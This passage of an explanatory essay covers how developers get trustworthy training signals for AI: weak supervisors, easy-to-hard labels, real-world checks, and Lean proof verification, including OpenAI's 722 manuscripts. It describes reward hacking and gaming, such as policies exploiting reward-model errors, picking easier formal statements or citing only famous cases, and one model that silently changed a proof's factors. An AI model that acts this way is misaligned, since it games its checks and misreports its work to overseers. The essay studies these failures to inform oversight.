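*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that student models gained more from supervisor models whose knowledge differed from their own, but that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Using a recent model as the supervisor may therefore give the student fewer wrong labels but leave the errors the two models share uncorrected.

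### Labelling only what experts can judge

A developer could also avoid wrong labels by asking experts about easier questions. A pharmacist can say with confidence whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but she may be much less sure about a patient who takes nine medicines and has failing kidneys. In easy-to-hard training, she labels only the questions she can judge, and the developer relies on the model to apply the same standard to the harder ones.

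In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using questions that ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. The models often did as well as models trained on hard questions with known answers. Labels for hard questions also cost more and contain more mistakes, so Hase and colleagues concluded that a developer who cares mainly about hard questions may still do better to buy labels for easy ones.

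Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model on people's labels for easier maths problems, then used it to score solutions to harder ones. The policy improved on the harder problems without human labels for them.

In both experiments, researchers could check the answers to the hard questions, and the models' original training text probably included similar material. Neither result shows that labels on questions people can answer will bring out knowledge people lack.

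Easy labels contain few systematic errors for the student to copy. But a developer can't use them to tell a human simulator from a truthful model, because the two give the same answers wherever the pharmacist is right. The developer would also need some hard questions with trustworthy answers.

### Checking answers against the world

Sometimes a developer can get a trustworthy answer without asking anyone to judge. What counts as a check, and how soon the result arrives, depends on the field:

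| Field | Check | Usual delay | Main cost | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Measure a product's properties or yield | Hours to weeks | Materials, instruments and laboratory staff | A wrong explanation, or danger at a larger scale |
| Medicine | Record what happens to patients | Days to years | Large studies, and possible harm to patients | Advice that was wrong for a patient who recovered anyway |
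| Law | Look up whether a cited case exists and is still good law | Seconds to minutes | Access to case databases and citators | A case that doesn't support the argument, or one the answer omits |
| Mathematics | Run a formal proof through a proof checker | Often minutes, after hours or more of translation | Computing, and people to check the statement | A statement that doesn't mean what its writer intended |

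A chemist could settle the question about propene and water by running the reaction, purifying the product and measuring its boiling point. Propan-2-ol boils at about 82 °C and propan-1-ol at about 97 °C, so the chemist can tell which one formed without a rater who knows the answer. A low yield is harder to interpret, because the model may have proposed a bad reaction or the chemist may have used damp glassware.

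Laboratory checks are also slow compared with training. The small *Autorubric* experiment marked 12,800 answers. If each needed an hour of laboratory work, the marking would take one chemist more than six years of full-time work. A developer could save time by testing each distinct proposal only once, or by training a model to predict the measurements. But the policy could exploit the predictor's errors, just as it exploits a reward model's.

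In medicine, a single patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose that, among patients like the man with the sore knee, ibuprofen raises the chance of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. A developer who rewarded advice whenever the patient didn't bleed would reward the dangerous advice 98% of the time and the safe advice 99%. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. No responsible physician would run it, because the danger is already known.

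Training on existing patient records avoids the new risk, but physicians don't choose treatments at random. If they give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those patients may do worse even though the drug helps. A model trained on the raw outcomes would learn to advise against the drug. Unlike chance differences between patients, this error doesn't shrink as the number of records grows.

Legal citations are much easier to check. A citator would have flagged the furniture seller's memo for relying on *Quill*. Similar checks already work on a large scale in medicine. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Even this simple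 check took some judgment, since the team used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones.

A citation check covers only a small part of a lawyer's work. A later court may overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest standing, so someone has to check which point a legal memo relies on. A policy rewarded for valid citations could also learn to cite only a few famous cases that always pass the check, or none at all. The outcome of a lawsuit is also a flawed reward, because it can take years and the side with the weaker argument sometimes wins.

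### Proofs that a computer accepts

Mathematics comes closest to having a complete check. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a computer can verify every step. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the others, even if the proof reads well.

Developers can use a proof checker's verdict directly as a training signal. In OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, an early example from 2022, a language model searched for Lean proofs of competition problems. OpenAI added each proof that Lean accepted to the training data, retrained the model and searched again. After eight rounds, the system proved 41.2% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 29.3% for the previous best. Nobody had to judge the proofs, though people had put together a set of formal problem statements that ranged from easy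 to hard.

Proofs written in ordinary language still need people to check them. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that AI would soon solve olympiad problems under competition conditions, partly because "you can't hire enough humans to grade" long proofs for training. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score the following month, writing its proofs in plain language. Three former olympiad medallists graded the proofs. OpenAI disclosed too little about the training to show what had replaced human graders there.

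Research proofs take far longer to grade. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its answers to First Proof, a challenge of research-level problems, was hard to establish without expert review. For a later round, the organisers paid experts to spend two days together grading the models' proofs. According to Scientific American, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

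Translating a proof into Lean can be much quicker if a model does the work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. The next month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said that finding the proof took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. Those hours understate the effort, because 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together, according to Quanta Magazine.

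### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, since one discovery may have several proofs or consequences. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI selected the results it considered significant. On average, each of these results took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

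Most of the results did not come with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. If each family has one main result, more than 210 main results have no formal proof. OpenAI warned that results it hadn't formalised could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on a construction from the first. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and some to correct what the manuscripts claimed. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the wrong sign. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits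 outside experts.

The withdrawals and revisions affected about 2% of the manuscripts, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because it covers only one day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about results without a Lean proof.

Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). At the end of November, Infobae still gave the share of formalised results as 42%, though that figure may be old. It also reported that OpenAI had corrected further manuscripts whose faults invalidated their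 conclusions.

Refereeing all 722 manuscripts by hand would take one mathematician nearly 14 years, even at an optimistic one week each. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had already recommended formal proofs wherever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

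Some of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and another mathematician could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A developer who rewards proofs only for passing Lean's check should expect some that are hard to read, because a proof gets the same reward whether or not anyone can understand it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing simple tests, the code also became harder to follow.

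### Checking that the statement means what it should

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It has no access to what the person who wrote the statement meant.

Fermat's last theorem implies, for example, that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. If the formal version omits the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Lean would accept it as a disproof of the faulty statement, although the theorem is true.

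Mistakes in formal statements are easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A mathematician who doesn't know this convention could approve a formula that doesn't mean what they think it means. The person who checks a formal statement therefore needs to understand both the mathematics and Lean.

A faulty statement also does more damage in training than in a single proof. If some of a policy's attempts exploit the missing word and others try to solve the real problem, only the exploits earn a reward, so training makes them more common. The risk is greater when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because it can earn the reward by choosing an easier statement.

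Even when the formal statement is correct, a Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the resulting valid proof.

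Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the argument for it. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that a successful Lean check is no reason to trust the paper's intermediate steps without ordinary review.

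The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the main result. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a developer who used Lean's result as the ground-truth label for the written paper would be rewarding an argument that Lean never checked.

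Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving all the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Their argument covers all possible texts, so a particular translation may still be easy to check. When they directed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma about derivatives, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

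Lean can therefore save experts much time without replacing them. To confirm a theorem, a mathematician needs to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the proof, which may run to hundreds of pages. How much they must read depends on the subject. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether the proof is convincing. Even with a Lean proof, experts would have to confirm that the formal definition of "exists" captures what the problem asks.
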